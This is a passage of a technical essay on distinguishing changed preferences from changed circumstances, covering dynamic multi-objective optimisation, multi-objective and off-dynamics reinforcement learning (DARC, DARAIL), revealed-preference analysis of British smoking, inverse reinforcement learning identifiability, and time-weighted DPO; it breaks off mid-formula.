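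Those tests combined an added objective with objective-function drift, so they may not have measured what researchers thought. Shang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Benchmark Test Suite for Dynamic Multi-Objective Optimization* that in the usual test problems, the formula for each objective depends on how many objectives there are. In one problem, the first objective's value at the decision (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is 0.5 when there are two objectives and 0.25 when there are three. Adding an objective therefore also changes the old ones, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the old Pareto set survives.

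Shang and colleagues built new test problems by defining up to ten fixed objectives and switching them on and off. They compared four specialised algorithms, and the one from Ruan and colleagues was best on most problems, particularly when changes came every 50 or 100 generations. The older two-population algorithm was competitive mainly when changes came every 25 generations.

*An Unbounded Archive-based Transfer Strategy for Dynamic Multi-Objective Optimization* then tested a simpler idea on some of these problems. Its algorithm saves every new solution it generates between two changes. After a change, it takes the undominated ones, scores them on any objective that was previously switched off, and uses them to start the next search. This beat restarting from random solutions in all 36 comparisons. The advantage was largest when there were few generations between changes. On one problem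 with mild changes, the archive scored 0.65 against 0.54 for random restarts with 25 generations, but 0.71 against 0.68 with 100.

The random restart in turn beat all four specialised algorithms in 32 of the 36 comparisons. This suggests that the quality of the basic search can matter more than how an algorithm responds to a change. It doesn't prove that the specialised algorithms' ways of reusing old solutions are worthless, because the random restart used a different underlying search algorithm from theirs.

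Including every conceivable objective from the start, to prepare for new ones, makes the Pareto set too large to be useful. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, counted the Pareto-optimal solutions in small artificial problems. These made up less than 5% of all solutions with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20. The share grows because dominance becomes rarer as objectives are added. If the objectives are independent and there are no ties, the chance that one of two random solutions dominates the other is 1/2^(m − 1) for m objectives, or one in two for two objectives and about one in 524,000 for 20. With so many objectives, storing the Pareto set would mean storing almost every possible decision, and choosing among them would be as hard as before.

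### Storing ways of acting

In reinforcement learning, a program learns through trial and error how to act over many steps. It learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Each policy has an expected total for every objective, so policies have a Pareto set just as heater settings do. A program can learn many of these policies in advance.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe two situations where this helps. In the *dynamic utility function* scenario, preferences change over time and the program switches to a policy that fits the new ones. Their example is military purchasing, where a new government may have different priorities from the one that placed the orders. They warn that switching has drawbacks, such as financial penalties and retraining. In the *review and adjust* scenario,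 a user who is unsure of her preferences chooses a policy, reviews it before it runs, and picks another if it no longer suits her.

A review can also reveal a missing objective. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic-control system that treats a city's pollution as one objective, until somebody notices on a map that levels are high around a school. The designers then split pollution into two objectives, one for the whole area and one for sensitive places. This changes the problem, so the program may have to learn new policies.

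If the user's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, the program needs only a *convex coverage set*, which contains at least one best policy for every possible choice of weights. This set can be very small, even though the weights can take infinitely many values. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) introduces Minecart, a test problem in which a cart digs for two ores and burns fuel. In the standard version, seven policies cover all the weights. One of them collects nothing, which is best when saving fuel has a high enough weight.

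The weights in Minecart represent prices, so they can change while the cart's owner still wants profit. By the definitions used here, this is environment drift, although in the program it looks the same as a change of taste. A stored set handles both the same way, provided someone supplies the new weights.

Learning the whole set in advance takes time, and much of it may be spent on weights that never occur. An older method by Natarajan and Tadepalli builds the set gradually. It saves each policy with its expected totals, and when the weights change, it starts from the saved policy with the highest weighted sum and continues learning. Abels and colleagues replaced the separate policies with one neural network that takes the weights as an input. They trained it on current and earlier weights together so that it would not forget what it had learned.

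Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, prove a stronger result. Under mild assumptions, a program can combine the policies in a suitable set to act optimally, without further training, on any new task whose reward is a weighted sum of features it already records. This covers any change of weights, but not a goal that depends on something outside those features, such as pollution near schools when the program has recorded only the city's total.

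For very large AI models, even a modest set of policies may be impractical. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative by Ramé and colleagues, who start from one trained model and fine-tune a separate copy for each objective. Developers can then blend the copies in different proportions to get different compromises between the objectives.

Someone still has to notice that the user's preferences have changed. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose that the system should watch the user's reactions, such as facial expressions, and switch to another stored policy when she seems displeased, without changing the policies themselves. They acknowledge that such a system corrects itself only after it has done something the user disliked. They add that her reactions might hint at objectives missing from the model, but this would not give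 the system a policy that serves those objectives. The paper reports no experiments.

All of these methods assume that each policy still has the effects it had when the program learned it. In *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) trained eight algorithms in randomly varied versions of six simulated tasks and compared the resulting sets of policies with the best known set for each version. A score of 1 would mean the two sets were equally good. The best algorithm scored 0.66 at landing a spacecraft, 0.28 at making a two-legged robot run, and 0.07 at playing *Super Mario Bros*.

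Even so, having a varied set of policies helped. In a task with a hopping robot, Teoh and colleagues used a fixed score that rewarded moving forward without falling over. The best policy on a normal floor was one trained with a high weight on speed, but on a slippery floor it was one that put more weight on keeping the body upright. Several of the multi-objective algorithms beat a program trained on that score alone, which had learned only one way of moving.

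Similarly, the jammed window in the office makes the room one degree colder than the dial shows, so with equal weights the best setting is now 2. The stored set contains this setting, but as the best one for someone who cares only about Ben. With a weight of 0.75 on Ben, the best setting is 2.5, which the set doesn't contain.

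## A damaged robot: treating a change of dynamics as a change of reward

The formulas for the jammed window were the same as if Ana and Ben had both wanted a warmer room. Robotics researchers use this kind of equivalence to prepare a robot for a fault. They train an undamaged robot and change its reward.

Suppose a robot arm on a rail has to stop as close as possible to two bins, at positions 0 and 2. If x is the commanded position, the objectives are x² and (x − 2)². If the belt then slips so that the arm stops 0.5 short of every command, the objectives become (x − 0.5)² and (x − 2.5)², and the best command with equal weights rises from 1 to 1.5. Moving both bins up the rail by 0.5 would have given the same formulas.

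At x = 1, a slipped belt and moved bins both give scores of 0.25 and 2.25, so a log of commands and scores cannot show which happened. A log of where the arm stopped would show 0.5 if the belt slipped and 1 if the bins moved.

Scoring each command by where the arm now stops turns any fault into a change of objectives, but the reverse isn't always possible. If only the second bin moves, from 2 to 4, the command x = 2 scores 4 on both objectives. With the bins at 0 and 2, no stopping point scores 4 on both, so no fault could have produced those scores.

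### A penalty for relying on what has changed

The arm makes a single decision, but a walking robot makes thousands, and each affects what it can do next. Its *dynamics* are the rule that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, asked how to prepare a policy for new dynamics (the target) when nearly all the practice has to take place under the old ones (the source). Their method, DARC, adds a correction to the reward at every step of practice:

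Δr = log p_target(s′ | s, a) − log p_source(s′ | s, a)

Suppose an action takes the intact robot to a certain state with probability 0.8, but takes the damaged robot there with probability 0.2. The correction is log(0.2 / 0.8), or about −1.39, so a step that used to earn a reward of 1 now earns −0.39. The correction is zero if the damage doesn't change a step's probability, and the penalty is infinite if the damage makes the step impossible.

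The formula comes from comparing two probabilities for a whole sequence of states and actions. One is the probability that the policy π produces the sequence in practice. Apart from the starting state, which is equally likely in both cases, this is the product over all steps of

p_source(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s)

The other describes what the designers would like to see, which is sequences that earn a high reward and that the damaged robot could also produce. Eysenbach and colleagues make this probability proportional to the product of

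p_target(s′ | s, a) × exp(r(s, a))

DARC looks for the policy that brings the practice sequences as close as possible to the desired ones. It measures the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over practice of the log of the first probability minus the log of the second. Logs turn products into sums, so each step adds

log p_source + log π − log p_target − r

Minimising this is the same as maximising r + (log p_target − log p_source) − log π, where the term in brackets is Δr. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are. Several standard learning algorithms already reward entropy, so any of them can run DARC once Δr is added to the reward.

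A single step can receive a bonus if the damage has made it more likely, but the average correction for an action is never positive. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the damage swaps the probabilities. The average correction is 0.8 × (−1.39) + 0.2 × 1.39, or −0.83. DARC therefore steers the robot away from actions whose effects have changed, and doesn't teach it to use their new effects.

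### Estimating the penalty with two classifiers

Calculating Δr directly would require a model of how both robots move, which is hard to learn for a complicated body. DARC instead trains two classifiers to guess whether a step came from the source or the target. One sees s, a and s′, and the other sees only s and a. By Bayes' rule,

Δr = log-odds of "target" given s, a and s′ − log-odds of "target" given s and a

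The second term is needed because some actions may be more common in the source data. Suppose the state and action in the earlier example occur four times as often there. The odds of "target" are then 1 to 4 before seeing the next state and 1 to 16 afterwards. The log-odds are −1.39 and −2.77, and subtracting the first from the second gives about −1.39, as before. When Eysenbach and colleagues left out the second classifier, performance was considerably worse.

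### Robots with a dead joint

They tested DARC on three simulated robots: an arm with seven joints, a two-legged runner called the half cheetah, and a four-legged "ant". In the target, one joint of each robot produced no force, whatever the policy commanded. They chose the joint whose loss most harmed a policy trained on the intact robot. In a fourth task, the half cheetah earned rewards for running either forwards or backwards, but the target had a wall three metres behind it. In most tasks, the program took one step in the target for every ten in the source.

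Policies trained in the source without the correction did much worse in the target than policies trained there directly. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat direct training with 5 to 10 times less experience in the target. The comparison used only three runs per task, and a simpler method, continuing to train the old policy on the damaged robot, worked about as well on the arm and the half cheetah with a dead joint.

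In one run with the arm, Eysenbach and colleagues recorded Δr but left it out of the reward for the first 100,000 steps. Δr fell steadily as the policy came to rely on the joint that would not work in the target. Once they added Δr to the reward, it rose again and reached zero after about a million steps. By then the intact arm was moving only in ways the damaged arm could match.

### When the correction fails

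DARC has a mathematical guarantee that its policy will earn close to the best possible reward in the target, but the guarantee depends on two conditions. First, everything that can happen in the target must also be possible in the source, since otherwise the robot could not practise it. The wall experiment violated this condition, because the source had no wall for the half cheetah to bounce off, but DARC still worked. Second, the best policy for the target must earn about the same reward in the source. This holds for a dead joint, because an intact robot can do whatever the damaged one does by not using that joint. Eysenbach and colleagues add that the source dynamics must be random enough.

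DARC fails with the slipped belt. Every command now ends in a different place from before, so every command has an infinite penalty and the correction can't distinguish between them. If the arm's stopping position always had a small random error, the penalties would be finite, but their average would be the same for every command. The corrected reward would still be highest at x = 1, although the best command is now 1.5.

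The paper's archery example seems to contradict this, but it uses a different objective from DARC's. An archer practises outdoors, where the wind means the best aim is 0.8 degrees to the left, and competes indoors, where the best aim is straight ahead. Eysenbach and colleagues plot the log of the average exponentiated corrected reward for the outdoor range, and find that maximising it gives an aim that works well indoors. DARC maximises the ordinary average, which they report "did not yield meaningful results" here, as the slipped belt would suggest.

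In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024), Guo, Wang and colleagues reversed the dead-joint experiment by training a policy on a damaged robot and then using it on an intact one. The best policy for the intact robot uses the joint that is dead in training, so it does badly on the damaged robot and the guarantee no longer applies. They also found that DARC learned arbitrary commands for the dead joint, which hurt performance once the joint worked.

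Their repair, DARAIL, first runs DARC and records the states the robot passes through during practice. A second policy then learns to produce the same sequence of states in the target, using whatever actions are necessary. Copying the actions would only reproduce DARC's policy. With the slipped belt, DARC would teach the arm to stop at 1 by commanding 1. The second policy would learn to stop at 1 under the new dynamics by commanding 1.5, which is correct.

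The table shows some of the total rewards that Guo and colleagues report.

| Change from source to target | Robot | DARC in the source | DARC in the target | DARAIL in the target | Best in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dead joint starts working | half cheetah | 6,995 | 4,133 | 7,067 | 8,543 |
| gravity rises by half | half cheetah | 4,897 | 653 | 4,093 | 6,894 |
| gravity falls by half | ant | 348 | 2,058 | 990 | 3,380 |

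When gravity rose, DARC's policy earned 87% less reward in the target environment than in the training environment, and DARAIL recovered most of the loss. When gravity fell, DARAIL did worse than DARC on the ant, probably because DARC's behaviour in the training environment was too poor to be worth imitating. In the original experiment, where the robot was intact in training and damaged in use, the two methods performed about equally well.

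### Later methods

*DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) applies the same correction to fixed datasets, for cases where no further practice is possible, and tests it on a real four-legged robot. *DADiff* (Chen, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts a penalty from the reward, but estimates the mismatch with a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators. It reports an average improvement of 8.7% across 16 tasks, and 42.3% on a half cheetah with a damaged thigh joint. Methods that change the reward did badly on some other tasks, including a one-legged hopper with an enlarged head. On those tasks, a version of DADiff that leaves the rewards unchanged and learns only from the source steps that best match the target did much better.

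In *ODRL*, an independent comparison of this family of methods, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that no method was best for every kind of change, and that simply pooling the source and target data often worked well. DARC was one of only two methods that did comparatively well at controlling a robotic hand. But on the tasks where they compared source and target performance, DARC usually did fairly well in the source and poorly in the target, much as Guo and colleagues found.

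Other researchers correct the data or the model and leave the goal unchanged. The method in *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) estimates which action would produce an old movement under the new dynamics, and relabels the old data with that action. With the slipped belt, it would relabel a stop at 1 with the command 1.5. *MOBODY* (2025) learns the target dynamics from plentiful source data and a little target data.

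### A reward nobody wants

In the archery example, the corrected reward is highest for a shot that misses the outdoor target. Nobody wants the archer to miss, so the reward is useful only for its effect on how the archer later shoots indoors.

Eysenbach and colleagues showed the same effect with a simulated humanoid whose task reward they set to zero. In the source environment, every run lasted 300 steps, while in the target environment a run ended as soon as the robot fell over. DARC taught the robot to stay standing for nearly the whole run. This behaviour came entirely from the difference in dynamics, although an observer might conclude that the robot's designers had rewarded standing.

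An exact version of the equivalence exists too. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any change of dynamics, some change of reward keeps the old policy optimal. Let V(s) be the value of state s, meaning the most reward the robot could expect from there under the old dynamics, and let γ be the discount on future rewards. The new reward is

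r(s, a) + γ × (average V(s′) under the old dynamics − average V(s′) under the new)

If an action used to lead to a state worth 10 but now leads to one worth 6, and γ is 0.9, the reward for that action rises by 3.6. This exactly offsets the discounted loss, so the damaged robot's best policy is the same as before the damage. Adamczyk and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards may not be of interest in themselves.

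Swapping the old and new dynamics in this formula gives an exact version of DARC's correction, and for the slipped belt it gives the correct choice of 1.5. But it requires the values of states under the new dynamics, which are known only after solving the new problem, so unlike DARC's inexact correction, it saves no work.

The equivalence is about which behaviour is optimal, and very different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, so it gives no reason to think that a fault has changed anyone's goals. It also makes sense to store the correction, Δr, separately from the reward, because Δr depends only on the dynamics. If the owner starts to care more about saving energy than about speed, the same formula for Δr still applies. If a mechanic repairs the joint, the designers can drop Δr and go back to the original reward, whereas a single function that mixed the two would go on penalising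 the use of a healthy joint.

Rewards learned from demonstrations can accidentally mix the objective with the environment's dynamics. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) learned rewards from behaviour in a maze and then altered the maze. The only learned reward that consistently led a new policy to the goal depended on the robot's state alone. Rewards that also depended on its actions encouraged the old route, which was now blocked. In a similar test in *f-IRL* (2020), a reward learned from a healthy walking ant taught an ant with two broken legs to crawl forward, using the broken legs as supports. The *f-IRL* team could not reproduce the performance that the 2017 paper reported for its own method, so it is unclear how well that method transfers.

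A reward that depends only on states also rules out some reasonable goals. The half cheetah's reward, for example, penalises forceful movements, which are actions. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) consider the restriction too strict in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*. Their method lets the reward depend on actions, but first converts states and actions into a form that keeps as little information as possible about the dynamics.

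## British smokers: did tastes change or did prices?

Eysenbach and colleagues knew which of their robot's joints was broken. Someone who sees only behaviour has to infer what changed, a problem economists have struggled with for decades. Tobacco consumption in Britain fell between 1980 and 2000, while tobacco became more expensive relative to other goods. If smokers cut down only because of the price, this was environment drift. If they would have smoked less even at the old price, their preferences may have drifted too.

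### Explaining behaviour with stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists should stop using changes in taste to explain behaviour. They treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, so when behaviour changes, they think economists should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

This requires a broad idea of price. In Stigler and Becker's model, a household combines goods with time, skill and experience to produce what it really wants, such as the enjoyment of music. Each thing it produces has a *shadow price*, the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of enjoyment and an experienced listener two. Experience has halved the shadow price of enjoyment, so the experienced listener may listen more even though her desire for enjoyment hasn't changed. They call this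 accumulated experience "consumption capital".

Heroin, by contrast, is harmfully addictive. Taking it now reduces the euphoria that later doses produce, so the shadow price of euphoria rises. If the user's demand for euphoria responds little to its price, she takes more heroin to compensate, even though she ends up with less euphoria. The model also predicts that a tax should reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods relatively little.

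Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) sets out the main objection. Whenever behaviour changes, an economist can look for something that changed at the same time and add it to the utility function, which then stays stable. If nothing observable changed, the economist can assume that something unobservable did, such as consumption capital. Jacobs cites Cowen's complaint that there is little difference between saying that listening makes music more relaxing and saying that it increases the taste for music.

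The objection is weaker when the hidden variable depends on something measurable, such as hours of listening. The opposite view has the same problem, because an economist who lets tastes change freely can also explain any behaviour.

The earlier test of whether anyone now values the same outcome differently does not settle the matter either, because the answer depends on how the outcome is defined. If the outcome is an hour of music, the experienced listener values it more than she used to, so her preferences have drifted. If the outcome is enjoyment, she values it as much as before, but an hour of music now gives her more of it. Stigler and Becker in effect keep redefining the outcome until its value stops changing.

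### What two purchases can show

Revealed preference theory makes more progress by using recorded prices. It assumes that if someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she likes the first at least as much.

Suppose a buyer can choose between two goods. When each costs 1 per unit, she buys five units of each. The price of the first good then doubles to 2 while the second stays at 1, and she has 15 to spend, just enough to buy five of each again.

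| Bundle | Cost at prices (1, 1) | Cost at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10 | 15 |
| (3, 9) | 12 | 15 |
| (6, 3) | 9 | 15 |

If she now chooses (3, 9) over (5, 5), her tastes may well be stable, because she couldn't afford (3, 9) the first time.

Buying (6, 3) doesn't fit stable tastes, because no fixed ranking of the bundles fits both of her choices. The first time, she chose (5, 5) although (6, 3) would have left her with money to spare, so she strictly preferred (5, 5), provided that she always likes having more. The second time, she chose (6, 3) although she could still afford (5, 5).

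The test can reject stable tastes but can't confirm them, because a buyer whose tastes had changed might also have bought (3, 9). The test also loses power when people get richer. If the buyer had 30 to spend the second time, any bundle that used it all would have cost at least 15 at the old prices, which is more than she had the first time, so no purchase could produce a contradiction. According to Jacobs, studies of historical spending have rarely found contradictions, perhaps because incomes mostly rose over the periods they covered. Laboratory experiments that avoid this problem have found many.

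A contradiction can also arise because the buyer made a mistake or chose carelessly. Jacobs points out that economists can only test stable preferences and rational choice together, because a test of either one assumes the other.

### The smallest change of taste

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, asked how much tastes would have to change if prices explained as much as they could. They write a buyer's utility in period t as

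v(q) + αₜ × q₁

Here q is the bundle and q₁ is the amount of the first good, tobacco. The function v never changes. αₜ is the extra value of each unit of tobacco compared with the first period, and is negative if the buyer has come to like tobacco less. The program finds the values of αₜ that fit all the purchases and have the smallest sum of squares.

For the buyer of (6, 3), the smallest change of taste that explains her purchases is α = 1. We scale utility so that one unit of money was worth one unit of utility to her in the first period. She turned down (6, 3) then, although it would have saved her one unit of money. If v is concave, which means roughly that extra units add less and less, v must therefore be at least 1 lower for (6, 3) than for (5, 5). The bundle (6, 3) contains one more unit of the first good, so she will choose it later only if α is at least 1.

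A buyer whose tastes had never changed would make the same purchases if she faced a different price for the first good, the *virtual price*:

virtual price = actual price − α / (utility of one unit of money)

If money is worth as much to the buyer of (6, 3) as before, her virtual price is 2 − 1 = 1, so she behaves as if the price had never doubled. For someone losing the taste for tobacco, α is negative and the virtual price is higher than the shop price, so Adams and colleagues compare an effective health campaign to a "taste-tax". A smoker whose taste has fallen far enough would have to be paid to smoke as much as she used to.

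A change in taste and a change in a hidden price produce the same purchases, just as a slipped belt and moved bins produced the same scores. The tobacco study can separate changes in taste from changes in price only because the actual price is on record.

Even then, the model is very flexible. Adams and colleagues prove that if the amount of the first good is different in every period, changes of taste for that good alone can explain any series of purchases. Finding values of α that fit is therefore no evidence for the model. The size of the smallest values that fit is informative, but it depends on the assumption that tastes changed only for tobacco.

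### Six groups of smokers

The data come from the UK Family Expenditure Survey, which records the spending of 7,000 randomly selected households each year. Adams and colleagues used every second year from 1980 to 2000, partly to reduce the influence of habit. They looked at people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, since fewer than 5% of smokers start after 25. They split these people into those who had left school by 15, the legal minimum age at the time, and those who had stayed longer. Within each group, they took the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles of the share of spending that went on tobacco, and called these light, moderate and heavy smokers.

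The survey samples different households each year, so it can't show how one person's smoking changed. Adams and colleagues therefore assume that people keep their rank within their education group, so that someone at the 75th percentile in 1980 is still there in 2000. They call this "strong but not incredible".

Rising incomes can hide contradictions, so they estimated what each education group would buy with a budget chosen to prevent this. The budget starts at the median in 1980 and is then just enough to buy, at the new prices, what the group would have bought two years earlier. The budget of 15 in the example follows the same rule. The table shows the estimated share of this budget spent on tobacco.

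| Education | Year | Light smokers | Moderate smokers | Heavy smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left school by 15 | 1980 | 6.7% | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| Left school by 15 | 2000 | 3.0% | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| Stayed longer | 1980 | 1.3% | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| Stayed longer | 2000 | 0% | 0.6% | 2.5% |

Adams and colleagues conclude that the rise in price alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any of the six groups. The estimated tastes of the two education groups differed significantly among light and moderate smokers, but not among heavy smokers.

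They also conclude that tastes shifted further among the more educated, but the evidence is less direct. The program fits one function v to all six groups and measures every taste against that of the less educated heavy smokers in 1980. More educated light smokers spent 1.3% of their budgets on tobacco that year, compared with 10.7% for the less educated heavy smokers, so their α must be negative from the start. The estimates for five of the groups therefore combine changes since 1980 with differences that already existed. The estimates measure change alone only for the less educated heavy smokers, and in several years the estimate for this group was not significantly different from zero.

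People often smoke and drink together, so Adams and colleagues split moderate and heavy smokers into lighter and heavier drinkers and repeated the analysis. Tastes changed very little among heavy smokers who also drank heavily, whatever their education. In the detailed results, the difference between education groups was significant only for moderate smokers who drank little. But Adams and colleagues conclude that there was a difference for everyone except heavy smokers who drank heavily, so this part of the evidence is hard to interpret.

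### Tastes or information

Smokers also learned more about the risks during these years. Between 1984 and 1996, belief that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45% to 83% among the more educated and from 40% to 72% among the less educated. Adams and colleagues also give a 1984 figure of 26% for everyone, which is inconsistent with the group figures, but awareness rose a great deal on any of these numbers. They suggest that this information may have changed tastes, and leave a formal test for later work.

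It probably didn't change anyone's tastes. Someone who gives up smoking because she has learned that it causes heart disease may enjoy cigarettes and value her health exactly as she did before. The effects of smoking haven't changed either, only her beliefs about them. Stigler and Becker treat knowledge this way when they discuss advertising, and remark that berries are not food to someone who doesn't know whether they are poisonous. Jacobs notes that Becker and Murphy later explained the fall in American smoking as a rational response to new information.

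So α reflects everything that made people buy less tobacco at a given price and budget, including news about tobacco's effects. Their reasons for buying less matter for predicting what they will do next. If new research showed that some tobacco product was harmless, people who had stopped out of fear might start again, while people who had come to dislike smoking would not.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

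*Inverse reinforcement learning* applies the same idea to behaviour over many steps. It tries to work out what reward function would make an observed policy the best one. Changes in the dynamics correspond to the changes in prices that the smokers faced.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies an agent that maximises its reward plus an entropy bonus for varying its actions, which DARC also used. Such an agent chooses better actions more often, but not always. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of it choosing one action over another show how much better that action is. If the agent always took the best action, its choices would show only which action was best.

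Even with this extra information, one environment is not enough. If the weight on the entropy bonus is 1, the policy π is optimal for the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (average V(s′) after action a)

for any function V whatsoever. As before, V(s) is the value of state s and γ the discount on future rewards. Behaviour doesn't show whether someone takes an action for its own sake or for where it leads, so the observer can choose the values freely and adjust the rewards to match.

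Suppose a woman moves between two rooms, A and B. At each step she either stays or tries to change rooms, with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. Both of these reward functions explain her behaviour perfectly:

| Action | She is indifferent | She has strong preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | −9 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 1 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | 10 |

With the strong preferences, being in B is worth 10 more than being in A. Moving there loses her 9, which cancels the discounted gain of 0.9 × 10. Once in B, she can leave and get 10 immediately, or stay and get 1 plus a discounted gain of 9. Her options in each state have the same value, so she picks at random, as she would if she were indifferent.

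Suppose the door on A's side is now locked, so that trying to leave A fails. If she is indifferent, she will still try the door half the time. If she has the strong preferences, each attempt lowers her reward by 9 and gains her nothing, so she will try it about once in 8,000 choices. The change in dynamics makes it possible to tell apart two reward functions that looked identical before.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two agents have the same reward function but face different dynamics or discount future rewards differently, and suppose that the equation

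w(s) − γ₁ × (average w(s′) in environment 1) = u(s) − γ₂ × (average u(s′) in environment 2)

can hold for every state and action only if w or u is constant. This condition means that the two environments are different enough for their ambiguities not to overlap. Then either no single reward function fits both agents, or the observer can recover the reward up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour. The locked door meets the condition.

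The condition is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They built a matrix from the transition probabilities and discount factors of the two environments, and proved that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank (the number of independent equations it contains) is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. For the two rooms, 2n − 1 is 3. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required.

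In more realistic problems, part of the state may change independently of the agent and the rest of the state. The reward then can't be identified, however many environments we observe the agent in. For instance, nobody's actions affect the weather, so a bonus for windy days would never change what anyone does, and we couldn't tell from behaviour whether the bonus exists.

An observer may still be able to predict behaviour without knowing the full reward. Rolland and colleagues simulated an agent moving on a grid while wind pushed it. After four experts acted under different wind patterns, further experts revealed nothing more about the reward. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it produced the right policy for a new wind pattern.

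These theorems require the observer to know each agent's policy, the dynamics, the discount factors and the weight on entropy, and they require the agents to optimise in the way the model assumes. Rolland and colleagues extend the results to estimated dynamics and to some other forms of randomness in choice, but acknowledge that people don't follow this idealised model.

### When tastes and circumstances change together

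The theorems also assume that the reward stays the same. Rolland and colleagues suggest that instead of two experts, one could observe a single expert whose environment varies over time, "but with fixed reward". They think this would be especially useful in economics. Over twenty years, a fixed reward is a strong assumption, because the events that change people's circumstances often change their preferences too.

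If the condition fails, a change in the environment can mislead the observer. Suppose a man likes his room at 19°C and sets his heater dial to x = 1. A window then jams open, making the room one degree colder at any given setting. If he still wanted 19°C, he would turn the dial up to 2, and an observer could infer that he cares about the temperature. But if he now prefers 18°C, he will leave the dial at 1. An observer who assumes his tastes are fixed will conclude that he cares about the dial setting, perhaps because of the heating bill, and will wrongly predict that he would leave it there if the window opened further.

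Sometimes we can detect the mistake because no single reward function fits the behaviour in both environments. This contradiction is the counterpart of buying (6, 3) after (5, 5), and it is more likely to appear when there are many actions to compare. With 18 states and five actions, a reward function consists of 90 numbers. In the random environments that Rolland and colleagues tested, the undetectable changes of reward span only 35 of those 90 dimensions, so with perfect data an arbitrary change would almost certainly produce a contradiction. With real data, however, a contradiction could also come from sampling error or from someone who doesn't choose optimally.

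A fixed reward is a more plausible assumption when the environment is changed deliberately and quickly. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments, as a psychologist might rearrange a maze to find out what a mouse wants. They assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the agent always acts optimally. If the observer can set the dynamics freely, a small number of well-chosen experiments can recover any reward that isn't constant, up to its scale and an added constant. A psychologist could finish such experiments before the mouse's tastes had much time to change, whereas Adams and colleagues had to rely on two decades of price changes.

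## A language model fine-tuned on dated preferences

Adams and colleagues could compare the tastes of 1980 with those of 2000 because the survey recorded when people bought their tobacco. Developers also gather comparisons of language-model answers over long periods, but the usual training methods ignore the dates. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) presents Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimization (NS-DPO), a method that gives a comparison less weight the older it is.

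### Training without a separate reward function

RLHF first fits a reward function to human comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, merges the two steps.

Let π(a | q) be the probability that the model gives response a to prompt q, and let π_ref be the model before this training. Developers want high rewards, but they also want to keep the good qualities of π_ref. They therefore maximise the average of

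r(q, a) − τ log(π(a | q) / π_ref(a | q))

A larger τ keeps the new model closer to the old one. The average of the log is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which DARC also used. The best policy has a known form:

π(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) × exp(r(q, a) / τ) / Z(q)

Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is intractable, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out. DPO avoids the calculation by solving the equation for the reward:

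r(q, a) = τ log(π(a | q) / π_ref(a | q)) + τ log Z(q)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(q) cancels. If somebody preferred a to b, the penalty becomes −log σ(h), where

h = τ log(π(a | q) / π_ref(a | q)) − τ log(π(b | q) / π_ref(b | q))

Developers can minimise this by adjusting the language model directly. The model's own probabilities now do the work of the reward function.

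A small τ makes the trained model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and π_ref gives both equally often. Fitting this preference exactly requires h = log 4. With τ = 1, the trained model would give A four times as often as B. With τ = 0.1, which Son and colleagues used for their language models, it would give A 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as often. If most people no longer prefer A, the model will still give it nearly every time.

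### Giving old comparisons less weight

NS-DPO starts from a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the reward depends on time:

P(a preferred to b, given q, at time t) = σ(r(q, a, t) − r(q, b, t))

The data come from times 1 to T − 1, and the model should suit people at time T. NS-DPO therefore fits only the reward at T and treats older comparisons as weaker evidence about it. A comparison from time t adds this to the loss:

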